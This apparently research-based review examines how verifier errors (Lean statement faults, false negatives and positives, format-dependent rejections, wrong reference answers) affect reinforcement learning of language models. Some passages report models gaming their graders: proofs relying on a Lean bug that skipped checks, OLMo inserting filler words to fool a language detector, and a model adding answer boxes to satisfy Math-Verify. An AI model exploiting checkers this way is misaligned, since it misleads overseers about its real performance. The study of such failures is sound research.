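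Proof assistants such as Lean seem to avoid these problems. A mathematician or a program translates a theorem into Lean's formal language, and a model writes a proof in the same language. A small program called the kernel then checks every step of the proof, so a response cannot earn a reward through two mistakes that cancel out.

A proof assistant's kernel checks only that a proof is valid for the formal statement. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) examined whether such statements express the intended problems. Their automatic checks covered 13 versions of five widely used problem sets, about 10,000 problems, and produced 4,833 warnings, of which 398 came with a mechanical proof of a fault. Neither number can be used as a rate of faulty problems, because several versions repeat the same problems and half of the 398 proven faults concern unproved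 axioms in a single set.

Subtraction is one source of faults. In Lean, the natural numbers start at 0 and have no negatives, so 2 − 3 is defined as 0. The statement that (n − 1) + 1 = n for every n is true for integers. If the translator declares n to be a natural number, the statement is false and has no proof, because the left side is 1 when n is 0. A false statement can also become true. The equation n − (n + 1) = 0 is false for every integer, but it is true for Lean's natural numbers and easy to prove.

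Contradictory assumptions also make a problem trivial, because any conclusion follows from a contradiction. An earlier version of one combinatorics problem had such assumptions, so a valid proof needed only to derive the contradiction.

In training, a model learns nothing from an unprovable statement, as with an answer key that no response can match. A statement that is too weak rewards the model for proving something easier. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found both effects in test scores. They corrected the statements of 20 problems with proven faults, none of which two proving models had solved. One model then solved three of the problems, and the other solved two. In another set, correcting statements that were too weak lowered the models' pass rates.

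The software around the kernel can also fail. A bug in older versions of Lean let one command report success without a proper check, and at least three published proofs by a DeepSeek model depended on it. Lean's developers have fixed that bug, but software updates do not correct mistranslated problems. When the AI system Aristotle solved Problem 124 from a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős, it proved a weaker version than Erdős had intended. People noticed the mistranslation only because the proof was trivial.

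## What random grading errors do to training

Random grading errors are the simplest to analyse. Their probability depends only on whether the answer is right, as if the checker graded each answer correctly and then sometimes flipped the grade at random. Researchers can create such errors by flipping rewards during training, which lets them set the error rates exactly.

### How errors shrink the signal

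Let a be the false positive rate and b the false negative rate. A correct answer earns 1 with probability 1 − b and otherwise 0, so its average reward is 1 − b. A wrong answer earns a on average. The gap between them is

J = (1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

J, known in statistics as Youden's index, is 1 for a checker that makes no errors and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate.

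Suppose a checker accepts 2% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones. Correct answers receive an average reward of 0.80 and wrong ones 0.02, so J is 0.78. If half the responses are correct, the mean reward is 0.41, and correct and wrong responses average 0.39 above and below it. Without errors, both distances would be 0.5. Dr. GRPO uses these distances directly, so it keeps 78% of its signal and needs roughly 28% more steps to make the same progress.

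GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which the errors change. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) shows that this multiplies the signal by a second factor, the standard deviation without errors divided by the standard deviation with them. The table applies the paper's formula to the same checker, assuming large groups.

| Correct responses | Standard deviation without errors | Standard deviation with errors | Signal left in GRPO |
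|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.22 | 0.24 | 72% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.49 | 79% |
| 95% | 0.22 | 0.43 | 40% |

When the model solves a problem almost every time, false negatives cause most of the variation in reward, and GRPO shrinks the useful part of the signal when it divides by that variation. Swapping the two error rates reverses the order of the values in the last column. False negatives therefore weaken the signal most on easy problems, and false positives weaken it most on hard ones.

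J describes only the average effect. If all 16 responses in a group are correct, an error-free checker produces no update. A checker that rejects 20% of correct answers will reject about three of them, and each of those three gets an advantage of −2.08 while the other thirteen each get +0.48. Because the rejections are random, they don't consistently penalize any notation or method, and their effects cancel over many groups, but they still make individual updates less reliable.

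### Learning, stalling and going backwards

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turn this into a prediction about whole training runs. Let w be the probability that the model answers a problem wrongly. In their simplest version, w changes at the rate

dw/dt = −η · (J/σ) · w²(1 − w)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything but J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. Above zero, wrong answers die out. At zero, there is no systematic change. Below zero, correct answers die out. As long as J is positive, its size affects how fast the model learns but not where it ends up, which the paper sums up as "rate, not fate". The model must solve the problem occasionally to begin with, since the equation gives no change when w is 1.

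Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model from Alibaba, on 10,239 Python problems. They graded each program with unit tests, then independently flipped some of the rewards. They ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps, with eight responses per problem and no KL penalty. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 separate validation problems on the first attempt.

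| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of change matches the prediction in every row, but the last change is too large for a J of −0.1, which should cause only a slow decline. Rad and colleagues suggest that failing models wrote longer responses. The training software gave 0 to any response that hit the length limit, which would have added false negatives.

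At a J of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives, and Rad and colleagues conclude that false positives are especially dangerous. Dividing by the standard deviation could explain the result without making false positives worse in general. If the model solved each problem 12.8% of the time, the average advantage of a correct response in a group of eight would exceed that of a wrong one by 0.75 with the false negatives and by 0.60 with the false positives. For a model that solved each problem 87.2% of the time, the two figures would swap. The equation also predicts that, late in training, wrong answers disappear faster if the checker makes no false negatives. Rad and colleagues cite this prediction in support of their experimental result, but it implies that false negatives do more harm at that stage. The finding may therefore apply only while a model is weak.

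### Flipping a whole group at once

Much higher error rates did little damage in a mathematics experiment. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 problems with PPO, again without a KL penalty. They reversed the reward of every response to a randomly chosen share of questions, so that correct answers earned 0 and wrong ones 1. With rewards reversed for 40% of questions, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% for error-free rewards.

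With rewards reversed on 40% of questions, the other 60% still push the model in the right direction, and J is 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2. Lv and colleagues may be right that responses with wrong answers still contain reasoning worth rewarding, but that isn't needed to explain the result. At 50%, J is zero, and training failed. Lv and colleagues describe this as a collapse, while Gupta and Joshi interpret it as the absence of learning that theory predicts.

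Lv and colleagues chose not to flip the rewards of individual responses, because they expected this to slow learning but have little effect on the final result. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared the two designs and found that flipping individual rewards did more harm than the design Lv and colleagues used. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 MBPP programming problems, with 16 responses per problem, and scored it by the average share of unit tests passed on 90 other problems.

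Reversing the grades of whole groups left the score late in training within 1 point of the error-free 89.0% at flip rates up to 20%, but lowered it by 2 points at 30% and 8 points at 40%. The true losses could be larger, since the 95% interval at a flip rate of 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

At a flip rate of 10%, the type of flip mattered:

| What the researchers flipped | Best score | Runs |
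|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.0% | 4 |
| All results for a group | 89.1% | 6 |
| All results for one response | 86.4% | 2 |
| One test result for one response | 85.4% | 2 |

J is 0.8 in all three noisy settings, so it cannot explain the difference. Reversing every grade in a group leaves the standard deviation unchanged and changes the sign of every advantage. If all 16 responses are correct, reversing their grades gives sixteen zeros and still no update. But flipping grades individually has an 81% chance of rejecting at least one of the 16, which gives correct responses different rewards. This probably matters a great deal on MBPP, where the trained model passes about nine tests in ten.

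The high tolerance in both studies therefore applies mainly to errors that reverse every grade in a group. Real checkers seldom make such errors, since a checker that rejects every correct answer to a problem doesn't usually accept every wrong one too.

Plesner and colleagues also tested unequal false positive and false negative rates, but their method gives the same distribution of advantages when the two rates are swapped. Gupta and Joshi cite the study as advice to prioritize precision, but in the current version of their paper, Plesner and colleagues write that their design cannot establish such a preference.

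### When a delay becomes a lasting loss

The best evidence that random errors only delay learning comes from Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, two models from different developers, to add and subtract decimals, a task they could grade without error. In separate runs, they made the checker randomly accept 20% of wrong answers or reject 50% of correct ones. The models learned more slowly but mostly ended close to where they finished with error-free grading. According to Gupta and Joshi, the exception was OLMo3-7B, which finished lower when half its correct answers were rejected.

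On harder tasks, training often stops before a model trained with grading errors catches up with one trained without them. None of the noisy runs in Rad and colleagues' experiment reached the error-free score in 1,410 steps, and the paper does not establish whether they eventually would have. If progress is proportional to J, training with a checker whose J is 0.2 takes five times as many steps as training with an error-free one. A developer who can't run that many steps ends up with a less accurate model.

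A KL penalty can make the loss permanent. Training settles where the penalty's pull towards the starting model balances the push from the rewards. Grading errors weaken that push, so training settles closer to the starting model. El Mansouri and colleagues derive a formula for the final success rate. If a model initially solves a problem 20% of the time and the penalty has a weight β of 1, the formula gives a final rate of about 68% without errors, and about 55% with 2% false positives and 20% false negatives. At a β of 0.1, the final rate exceeds 99.9% in both cases, so the effect depends heavily on the strength of the penalty.

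El Mansouri and colleagues found much larger losses in accuracy in practice than the other studies did. They used Dr. GRPO with a KL penalty and flipped the rewards of individual responses. The table shows accuracy after training, and the last column shows the results in the noisier setting with a correction for the errors.

| Model and task | No errors | 10% false positives, 20% false negatives | 30% false positives, 40% false negatives | The noisier setting with correction |
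|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3% | 69.4% | 62.2% | 68.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7% | 59.8% | 50.2% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 48.9% | 39.7% | 34.2% | 39.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8% | 51.0% | 52.6% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2% | 39.5% | 24.9% | 31.6% |

Across all the settings tested with Dr. GRPO, losses range from 0.2 points (Llama-3.2-3B in the noisier setting above) to 30.7 points (Llama-3.2-1B with 40% false positives and 50% false negatives). J alone cannot explain this spread, since Qwen3-4B lost 27 points and Llama-3.2-3B lost almost none at the same error rates.

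The training setup may explain part of it. Gupta and Joshi point out that the main experiments did not clip large updates, and that restoring clipping in a short test raised the result under noisy grading by about 6 points. They also list the study among those that rely on a single training run or a single pairing of model and judge.

The correction replaces each reward r with (r − a)/J. For the checker with 2% false positives and 20% false negatives, an accepted response would earn 1.26 and a rejected one −0.03, so correct answers would average exactly 1 and wrong ones 0. In Dr. GRPO, this amounts to dividing every advantage by J, which restores the balance with the KL penalty but also magnifies the random variation, consistent with the partial recovery in most rows. In GRPO, standardising the rewards would cancel the correction, so El Mansouri and colleagues also replace the divisor with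 an estimate of the error-free standard deviation.

Model family also matters, but not consistently across studies. In Lv and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B fell to 0% on MATH-500 when they reversed the rewards for 30% of questions, although the theory predicts slow improvement at that error rate (J = 0.4). They attribute the failure to the model's weak reasoning before training. But El Mansouri and colleagues found their most robust model in the Llama family and one of their most fragile in the Qwen family, so neither family is robust in general.

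### How broad the evidence is

In Gupta and Joshi's survey, which covers studies up to September 2026, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. Most tasks were mathematical, and few of the trained models had more than 32 billion parameters. The leading commercial models are probably much larger, and these studies provide little direct evidence about them.

The reliance on Qwen is a particular problem because some Qwen models improve even when the rewards carry no information. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 after training on random rewards, compared with 29.1 points for correct ones. Llama and OLMo2 models trained on random rewards improved little or got worse. J is zero for random rewards, so the theory predicts no systematic gain. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) lists Lv and colleagues' noisy-reward training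 among the methods whose gains on Qwen2.5 didn't carry over to Llama or OLMo.

One possible reason is that the model had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. Other researchers attribute the gains to clipping, which may amplify the model's existing tendency to reason in code, or to the model's general strength. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open. Until it is settled, a high MATH-500 score from a Qwen2.5 model is weak evidence that the model learned from the noisy rewards. The coding results of Rad and colleagues are stronger evidence of such learning, because their model gained only 0.6 points when J was zero.

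### Why real checkers don't make random errors

Random grading errors average out over training because the same error rarely recurs. But a rule-based checker that cannot parse 0.75 rejects it every time, so more training just repeats the error.

Errors also seem to cluster on particular problems, since failures are correlated within groups of eight responses. Suppose a checker grades 78% of problems perfectly and rejects every answer to the rest, perhaps because their reference answers are wrong. Its overall J is 0.78 if the model is equally accurate on both sets. But the model learns at full speed from the correctly graded problems and learns nothing from the others, however long training lasts.

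Egashira and colleagues add that random errors keep the same rates throughout training, while the rates of other errors can change as the model learns to trigger or avoid them. Plesner and colleagues saw signs of this when they replaced the unit tests with a small language model, Qwen3-4B, as the checker. Its recall stayed above 90%, and the rewards it gave kept rising after the true score had begun to fall. The best true score was 70.4%, well below the 81.7% they reached by reversing 40% of groups at random. This was a single run, but it shows that results with random flips can be a poor guide to what a real checker will do.

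An error linked to notation changes what the model learns as well as how fast. Suppose a checker accepts every correct fraction, rejects every correct decimal and never accepts a wrong answer. If the model writes half its correct answers in each form, the false negative rate is 50% and J is 0.5. Random errors at that rate would weaken the signal for correctness without favouring either notation, but this checker rewards only correct fractions, so training pushes the model towards fractions. Once the model writes only fractions, the false negative rate is zero and J is 1, although the checker hasn't changed.

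## Do rejected correct answers teach form at the expense of correctness?

A model that switches from decimals to fractions because its checker rejects decimals has learned something about form, but it may be just as good at arithmetic as before. Rejections like these teach form at the expense of correctness only if four things are true:

1. The checker rejects correct answers in a regular pattern.
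2. The model can change whatever triggers the rejection.
3. The training update favours the change.
4. The change itself makes the model's answers less accurate.

The first three often hold, at least in part, but there is little evidence for the fourth. In most experiments, models trained with such checkers still became more accurate, though often more slowly than models with better grading.

A checker that gives no reward for some correct answers leaves the model with less to learn from, whether or not the model changes how it writes. This is a simpler explanation for slower progress, so slower progress alone doesn't mean that the model has learned form in place of correctness.

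### Which rejections a model can learn to avoid

Rule-based checkers easily meet the first condition, but the second depends on how consistent the reference answers are. The false negatives that Xu and colleagues collected include pairs that call for opposite habits:

| Reference answer | Rejected response | Habit that would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| N = n | n | Name the variable |
| 16, 3, 1, 1 | w = 16, d = 3, a = 1, b = 1 | Leave out the variable names |
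| 600/7 | 85.71 | Give an exact fraction |
| 6.46 | 84/13 days | Round to a decimal |
| "A stopped clock shows the correct time more often." | "stopped" | Write a full sentence |
| 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 | The same numbers, labelled "Sequence 1" and "Sequence 2" | Write only the numbers |

A model that always gave exact fractions would match a reference answer of 600/7 but not one of 6.46. It might match more often if it used clues in the question to choose the form of its answer, for example if problems from one textbook series usually have rounded answers.

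Even when the reference answers are consistent, training can favour the accepted form only if the model occasionally uses it. This is a small obstacle for common notation, because a pretrained model will already use it some of the time. Gupta and Joshi cite one case with an ordinary checker, in which a model learned to add an answer box so that Math-Verify would accept its responses.

### What the update teaches in a group of eight

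Suppose a model answers a problem eight times. Three responses give the correct answer as a fraction, three give it as a decimal and two are wrong. The checker accepts only the fractions, so the mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is 0.48. GRPO then gives these advantages:

| Responses | Checker that rejects decimals | Error-free checker |
|---|---|---|
| 3 correct fractions | +1.29 | +0.58 |
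| 3 correct decimals | −0.77 | +0.58 |
| 2 wrong answers | −0.77 | −1.73 |

The update strongly favours fractions. Among correct responses, the advantage is 2.07 higher for a fraction than for a decimal. With an error-free checker, the two would have the same advantage.

The update still favours correct answers, but less strongly. The six correct responses have an average advantage of +0.26, which is 1.03 higher than the wrong ones' average. With error-free grading the gap would be 2.31, so about 45% of the signal for correctness remains in this group.

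The model learns about correctness only from the fractions. A correct fraction gets +1.29 and a wrong one gets −0.77, while every decimal gets −0.77, whether correct or not. But wrong answers earn no reward in either form, so the model cannot gain by writing fractions without solving the problem, as it could if fractions were rewarded regardless of correctness.

As the model gives more of its answers as fractions, the signal for correctness recovers. In the next table, there are still six correct responses and two wrong ones, but the number of correct ones written as fractions varies.

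| Correct fractions | Correct decimals | Advantage of a correct fraction | Advantage of every other response | Average gap between correct and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | none present | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 1 | +0.77 | −1.29 | 1.72 |
| 6 | 0 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 2.31 |

The first row shows why a strong preference for the rejected form can delay training, and the last row, which matches error-free grading, shows why the delay can end.

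If the rejected form is very common at the start of training, rejecting it can also make wrong answers more likely, because the probability it loses goes to other kinds of response, some of which may be wrong. Rad and colleagues treat a model's recurring ways of answering as sharing a fixed total of probability. When grading errors are random, the split among correct ways of answering changes separately from the split between correct and incorrect ones. When a checker rejects one particular correct way, the two splits affect each other.

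A small model of the same kind shows how. Give each kind of response a score, let its probability be proportional to the exponential of its score, and let the score change at the rate

probability × (reward − mean reward)

Suppose that at first 80% of responses are correct decimals, 10% are correct fractions and 10% are wrong. The score for decimals then falls much faster than the score for wrong answers because decimals are more common. Some of the probability that decimals lose goes to wrong answers, whose share rises from 10% to about 12.5% before declining towards zero. When the share of wrong answers peaks, about 30% of responses are correct fractions.

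In this example, accuracy dips by 2.5 points before it recovers. The dip would probably be smaller in a real model, because correct decimals and correct fractions share most of their working, which gets a positive advantage whenever it ends in a fraction. If half the correct answers are fractions, as in the group of eight, the small model predicts no dip.

### How a change of form could cost accuracy

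A lasting loss is possible if the accepted form makes the problem harder to solve. Suppose the model chooses between fractions and decimals at the start of each response and uses each half the time. It gets 90% of its decimal answers right, but only 60% of its fraction answers. If training moves it entirely to fractions and doesn't otherwise improve it, the results are:

| | Before training | After training |
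|---|---|---|
| Responses in fractions | 50% | 100% |
| Correct answers | 75% | 60% |
| Responses that earn a reward | 30% | 60% |
| Share of correct answers that the checker accepts | 40% | 100% |

In this case, the model does learn form at the expense of correctness. Its accuracy falls by 15 points while its reward doubles and the checker's recall on its answers rises to 100%. A developer tracking only reward and recall would conclude that training was going well.

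The example assumes that the model doesn't get better at fractions. But the same updates reward correct fractions over wrong ones, so the model should improve. The loss lasts only if its accuracy with fractions never passes the original 75%.

Rejecting correct answers is unlikely to teach form at the expense of correctness when the checker evaluates only the final answer, since the model can work in decimals and convert 0.75 to 3/4 in the last line. It is more likely to do so when the rejection depends on how the whole response is written. For example, a checker that accepted only answers reached in a particular language could train a model to reason in a language it handles badly.

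Training may also end before the model has recovered, leaving a model that has learned the new form but missed some of the practice in solving problems. More computing power may not close this gap. In experiments with random grading errors, *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports that sampling many more responses per problem didn't remove the loss in accuracy. A KL penalty also makes the new form harder to learn, because it penalises departures from the model's original way of writing.

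### When researchers choose the form to reject

Egashira and colleagues tested rejections of this kind directly, using the same two models and decimal arithmetic as in their runs with random errors. Each problem had three to six numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They set the difficulty so that both models started at about 20% correct and reached about 90% with error-free grading. Training ran for 500 steps, each with 64 new problems and four responses per problem, so no problem appeared in more than one step.

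Egashira and colleagues based the grading errors on `\[`, the LaTeX command that starts a formula on its own line, because it was the most common formatting pattern in training with an error-free checker. In one set of runs, the checker gave 0 to correct answers if the response contained the command, and in another, if the response lacked it.

They then tested the models on 500 new problems, with 16 responses to each. The table shows the share of responses that were correct.

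| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Error-free | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects correct answers that use the command | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that lack the command | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |

Penalising the command lowered each model's score by half a point or less. The models first stopped using it, then improved at arithmetic much as they would have with an error-free checker. Random rejections did more damage to OLMo3-7B, probably because the model could not avoid them by changing how it wrote.

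The exception is OLMo3-7B, whose accuracy finished 8.9 points below the error-free run when the checker required the command. Of the study's results, this comes closest to showing form replacing correctness, but a shortage of rewards could also explain it. If the untrained model seldom used the command, the checker would have rejected most of its early correct answers. The share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts also fell, from 96.2% to 90.0%, so lower consistency doesn't fully explain the loss. Neither figure shows whether writing separate formulas made the sums harder or whether the model needed more training. Its accuracy was still more than five times its level before training.

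A more extreme checker rejected correct answers whenever a language-detection library classified the response as English. At the start it rejected nearly all correct answers, so the models had to find another way of writing before they could learn much arithmetic.

A few exceptions can be enough to start this process. Suppose that one response in 100 is in another language and that a fifth of those are correct. With 256 responses per batch, training would reward one of these correct responses about every second step. It would usually be the only rewarded response in its group of four, with an advantage of +1.73, so responses like it would quickly become more common.

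Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo instead learned to insert repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its responses. Both models then improved at arithmetic, but after a longer delay than in the runs with the LaTeX command.

OLMo got around the rule against English by making its responses harder to read without putting them in another language, which isn't what anyone would want from such a rule. But the rule distorted its writing much more than its arithmetic, because a wrong answer still received no reward, so the model had to get the sum right as well as evade the detector.

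Delays also appeared in an instruction-tuned model, with other training algorithms and in OLMo3-32B. The larger model remained further behind its error-free run, but Egashira and colleagues had the resources to train it for only 250 steps.

A false negative that is harmless alone may matter when the checker also accepts wrong answers. In one test, the checker rejected English and accepted wrong answers that contained the word "Certainly", though the rule against English took priority. Qwen's training was only delayed, because it switched to Chinese and its Chinese answers naturally avoided the word, but OLMo's training collapsed under the same rules.

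These experiments have an advantage over most others because exact arithmetic let the researchers measure correctness separately from form, but the task was unusually favourable. Addition works the same way with or without separate formulas. The untrained Qwen model could also already solve 93.8% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts when it sampled with less randomness, so training mainly had to make an existing skill reliable. Egashira and colleagues acknowledge that real checkers can have several faults at once, and that their verdicts can depend on the problem as well as the answer. They also point out that if a checker rejects every answer in one subject, the model cannot learn that subject by changing its style.

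### Repairing the grades of an ordinary checker

Xu and colleagues trained models with the mistakes that an existing checker, Prime Verifier, naturally makes. It graded answers to 5,000 hard mathematics problems that were prone to false negatives. In a second set of runs, a small language model called TinyV rechecked every answer that Prime Verifier rejected, which added only 6% to the training time.

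If rejecting correct answers taught a model form at the expense of correctness, training with Prime Verifier should raise the model's reward while lowering its accuracy under a more lenient grader. If the rejections only removed some of the training signal, accuracy should rise under both graders, but less than it would with repaired grades.

The table gives the final accuracy. Xu and colleagues built the HardVerify-Math test from about 250 problems, each with at least one correct answer that Prime Verifier rejected. A language model graded this test, and Prime Verifier graded the other three.

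| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, Prime Verifier | Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Prime Verifier | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.64% | 68.68% | 62.65% | 69.08% |
| MATH-500 | 72.40% | 73.40% | 79.80% | 80.80% |
| AMC | 44.58% | 43.37% | 48.19% | 53.01% |
| OlympiadBench | 31.65% | 32.40% | 38.04% | 37.00% |
| Average of all four | 51.82% | 54.46% | 57.17% | 59.97% |
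| Average without HardVerify-Math | 49.5% | 49.7% | 55.3% | 56.9% |

The average for Qwen2.5-7B rose by 2.6 points, but by only about 0.2 points when HardVerify-Math is excluded. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the gain without HardVerify-Math is 1.6 points, which depends heavily on the AMC, an American school mathematics contest. The AMC percentages are consistent with a set of 83 problems, so the 4.8-point difference there would be four problems.

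The choice of grader could have biased these results in both directions. Training with Prime Verifier favours the answer forms it accepts, so using it to grade the three standard tests may have helped the models trained with it and hidden some of TinyV's benefit. On HardVerify-Math, the bias may run the other way. TinyV learned from language models' labels, which sometimes allowed rounding, so a language model that graded the test with similar leniency would favour models trained with TinyV.

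Some of the ten-point gain on HardVerify-Math may therefore come from matching the grader better. But the models trained with Prime Verifier alone also improved steadily on this test during training, even though it contains the kind of problem that Prime Verifier grades badly. This is evidence that rejecting correct answers loses training signal, and it is hard to reconcile with models learning form at the expense of correctness.

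Models trained only on problems with easily checked answers did no better on HardVerify-Math. Xu and colleagues trained these other models with Prime Verifier on 5,000 such problems from DeepScaleR, and they scored 53.0% and 55.8%. However, the two training sets also differed in other ways.

Early in training, Prime Verifier found no correct response to about 50% of the problems, but language models that regraded the responses found none for only 35%. On the 15% where the two gradings differed, the model had found a correct answer but received no reward for any of its attempts, so those attempts taught it neither correctness nor form. The difference narrowed later in training.

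However, false negatives remained common throughout training, averaging about 20% of all responses. This counts against full conformity, which would have brought them close to zero. One likely reason they persisted is that the reference answers conflicted, so no single habit would satisfy them all.

The model may still be partly conforming to the checker. Suppose 40% of responses are correct early in training and the checker rejects half of those, while 80% are correct later and the checker rejects a quarter of those. False negatives make up 20% of all responses at both stages, so this figure could stay constant even if the model became much better at matching the checker. To detect that improvement, a researcher would need to know what share of correct answers the checker rejected at each stage.

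Xu and colleagues also report that, by the end of training, Qwen2.5-7B had received at least one false negative on 46.7% of the problems. They attribute the rise in this share to the model trying more varied formats. But the share is cumulative, so it cannot fall, and it can rise even if the formats become less varied.

### Gains on tests where notation hardly matters

Huang and colleagues found a similar benefit from repairing grades, with better evidence that the gain reflected mathematical ability. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR twice, once with Math-Verify alone and once with a hybrid of Math-Verify and a small language model. The hybrid raised the average score on six tests from 55.0% to 57.3% but increased training time by 25.7%.

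The most informative gain was on the 2024 AIME, from 15.3% to 20.4%. AIME answers are all whole numbers, so a grader is unlikely to reject a correct one over notation. A model that had learned only to write answers in more varied forms would gain nothing there. The extra rewards seem to have helped the model solve more problems, which supports the lost-signal explanation.

The AIME has only 30 problems. Averaging 32 attempts at each reduces the chance variation between attempts but doesn't add problems. The gain equals about one and a half more problems solved. The scores also come from the best-performing point of each run. On OlympiadBench, which has many awkward answers, the score rose by only 0.3 points.

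Math-Verify supplied the training rewards, while the tests used a different grader, an evaluation script based on the Qwen team's. Both are rule-based and have similar recall, so they may reject many of the same forms of correct answers. If so, the evaluation would tend to favour the model trained with Math-Verify alone, and the hybrid's advantage appeared despite that bias.

The gain also appeared with other training data. On Skywork-OR1, a hybrid that used the specialised general-verifier raised the average from 58.7% to 60.6%. On general science data, where Math-Verify recognised only 47% of correct answers, the same hybrid raised the score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions, from 41.4% to 45.0%, or by about seven questions. Training with Math-Verify alone had already raised the score from 36.4% to 41.4%, so rejecting about half of the correct answers hadn't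 prevented the model from learning.

Huang and colleagues also compared the training rewards with GPT-4o's judgement of the same model's answers. If form were replacing correctness, the reward would be expected to rise while accuracy fell. This did not happen in the run with Math-Verify alone, where the two measures stayed close, but it did with one of their model-based checkers, which accepted wrong answers.

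More accurate grading doesn't always help this much. Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify judged answers far more accurately than Math-Verify but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. Correcting a false negative adds little if the model already gets enough reward from other correct answers to the same problem.

### Format-dependent errors with a larger cost

The largest losses appear in experiments by Cai and colleagues, who trained models with false negatives that depended on the answer's format. According to Gupta and Joshi, the uncorrected run scored 20.4 and a corrected run scored 31.2.

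The correction uses an estimate of the false negative rate to change how much weight the update gives to accepted and rejected responses. A small language model provides this estimate during training by rechecking about 10% of the answers that the rules reject. Because the correction uses only the average rate, it cannot identify which rejected answers were correct, but it can still reduce the harm from penalising them.

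The 10.8-point gain shows that format-dependent rejections can substantially reduce performance, but not how they do so. The correction could have restored lost signal, or it could have weakened the push towards a form in which the model reasoned less well. Distinguishing these explanations would require an error-free run for comparison and the model's accuracy in each form before and after training. With real checkers, where the errors were less severe, the correction gained between 1.2 and 2.8 points, similar to the average gains that Xu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues obtained by repairing grades.

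Gupta and Joshi report a more worrying result from Cai and colleagues, in which uncorrected grading errors reduced Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 73.9% to 43.9%. The model hadn't trained on this task, so the damage extended beyond mathematics. But the experiments included random errors as well as format-dependent ones, and Gupta and Joshi don't attribute the fall to either.

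Even if format-dependent errors caused the 30-point fall on ARC-Challenge, the model may still know the science. ARC-Challenge is a multiple-choice test, and a model that has learned to end every response with a mathematical expression could know the right option but fail to name it. Asking the same questions in several answer formats would show how much of the fall came from the way the model answered.

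## Errors that belong to the problem

When the stored reference answer is wrong, the checker rejects every correct answer, however the model writes it. The model can't adapt by changing its format, as it can when a checker rejects decimals but accepts fractions. The effect on training depends on whether the model ever gives the wrong answer that the checker accepts.

### Wasted problems and rewarded mistakes

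Suppose the model is again asked how many whole numbers there are from 0 to 100, including both ends, and answers eight times. Five responses give the correct answer of 101, two omit the step of adding 1 and give 100, and one gives 99. The table shows the GRPO advantages under three reference answers.

| Reference answer | Five responses with 101 | Two responses with 100 | One response with 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
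| 101 (correct) | +0.77 | −1.29 | −1.29 |
| 1010 (a typing error) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 (wrong by one) | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |

With 1010, all eight rewards are 0, so the problem wastes computing time but doesn't teach the model anything false. The same happens if the reference answer is right but the checker cannot match any correct response to it.

When the reference answer is 100, training makes the model more likely to leave out the step of adding 1 and less likely to answer correctly. On this problem, the checker rejects every correct answer and accepts two of the three wrong ones, so J is −0.67.

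Discarding groups with equal rewards, as *DAPO* does, doesn't help here. It removes the problem with the typing error, which was only wasteful, and keeps the problem that rewards a mistake.

In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call the two kinds of wrong reference answer inactive and active. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 problems from *DAPO*'s collection and replaced between 10% and 90% of the reference answers. Inactive replacements were strings the model was very unlikely to write, and active ones were wrong answers it had just given. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests, on which the model scored 24.8% before this training.

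| Share of reference answers replaced | Inactive | Active |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

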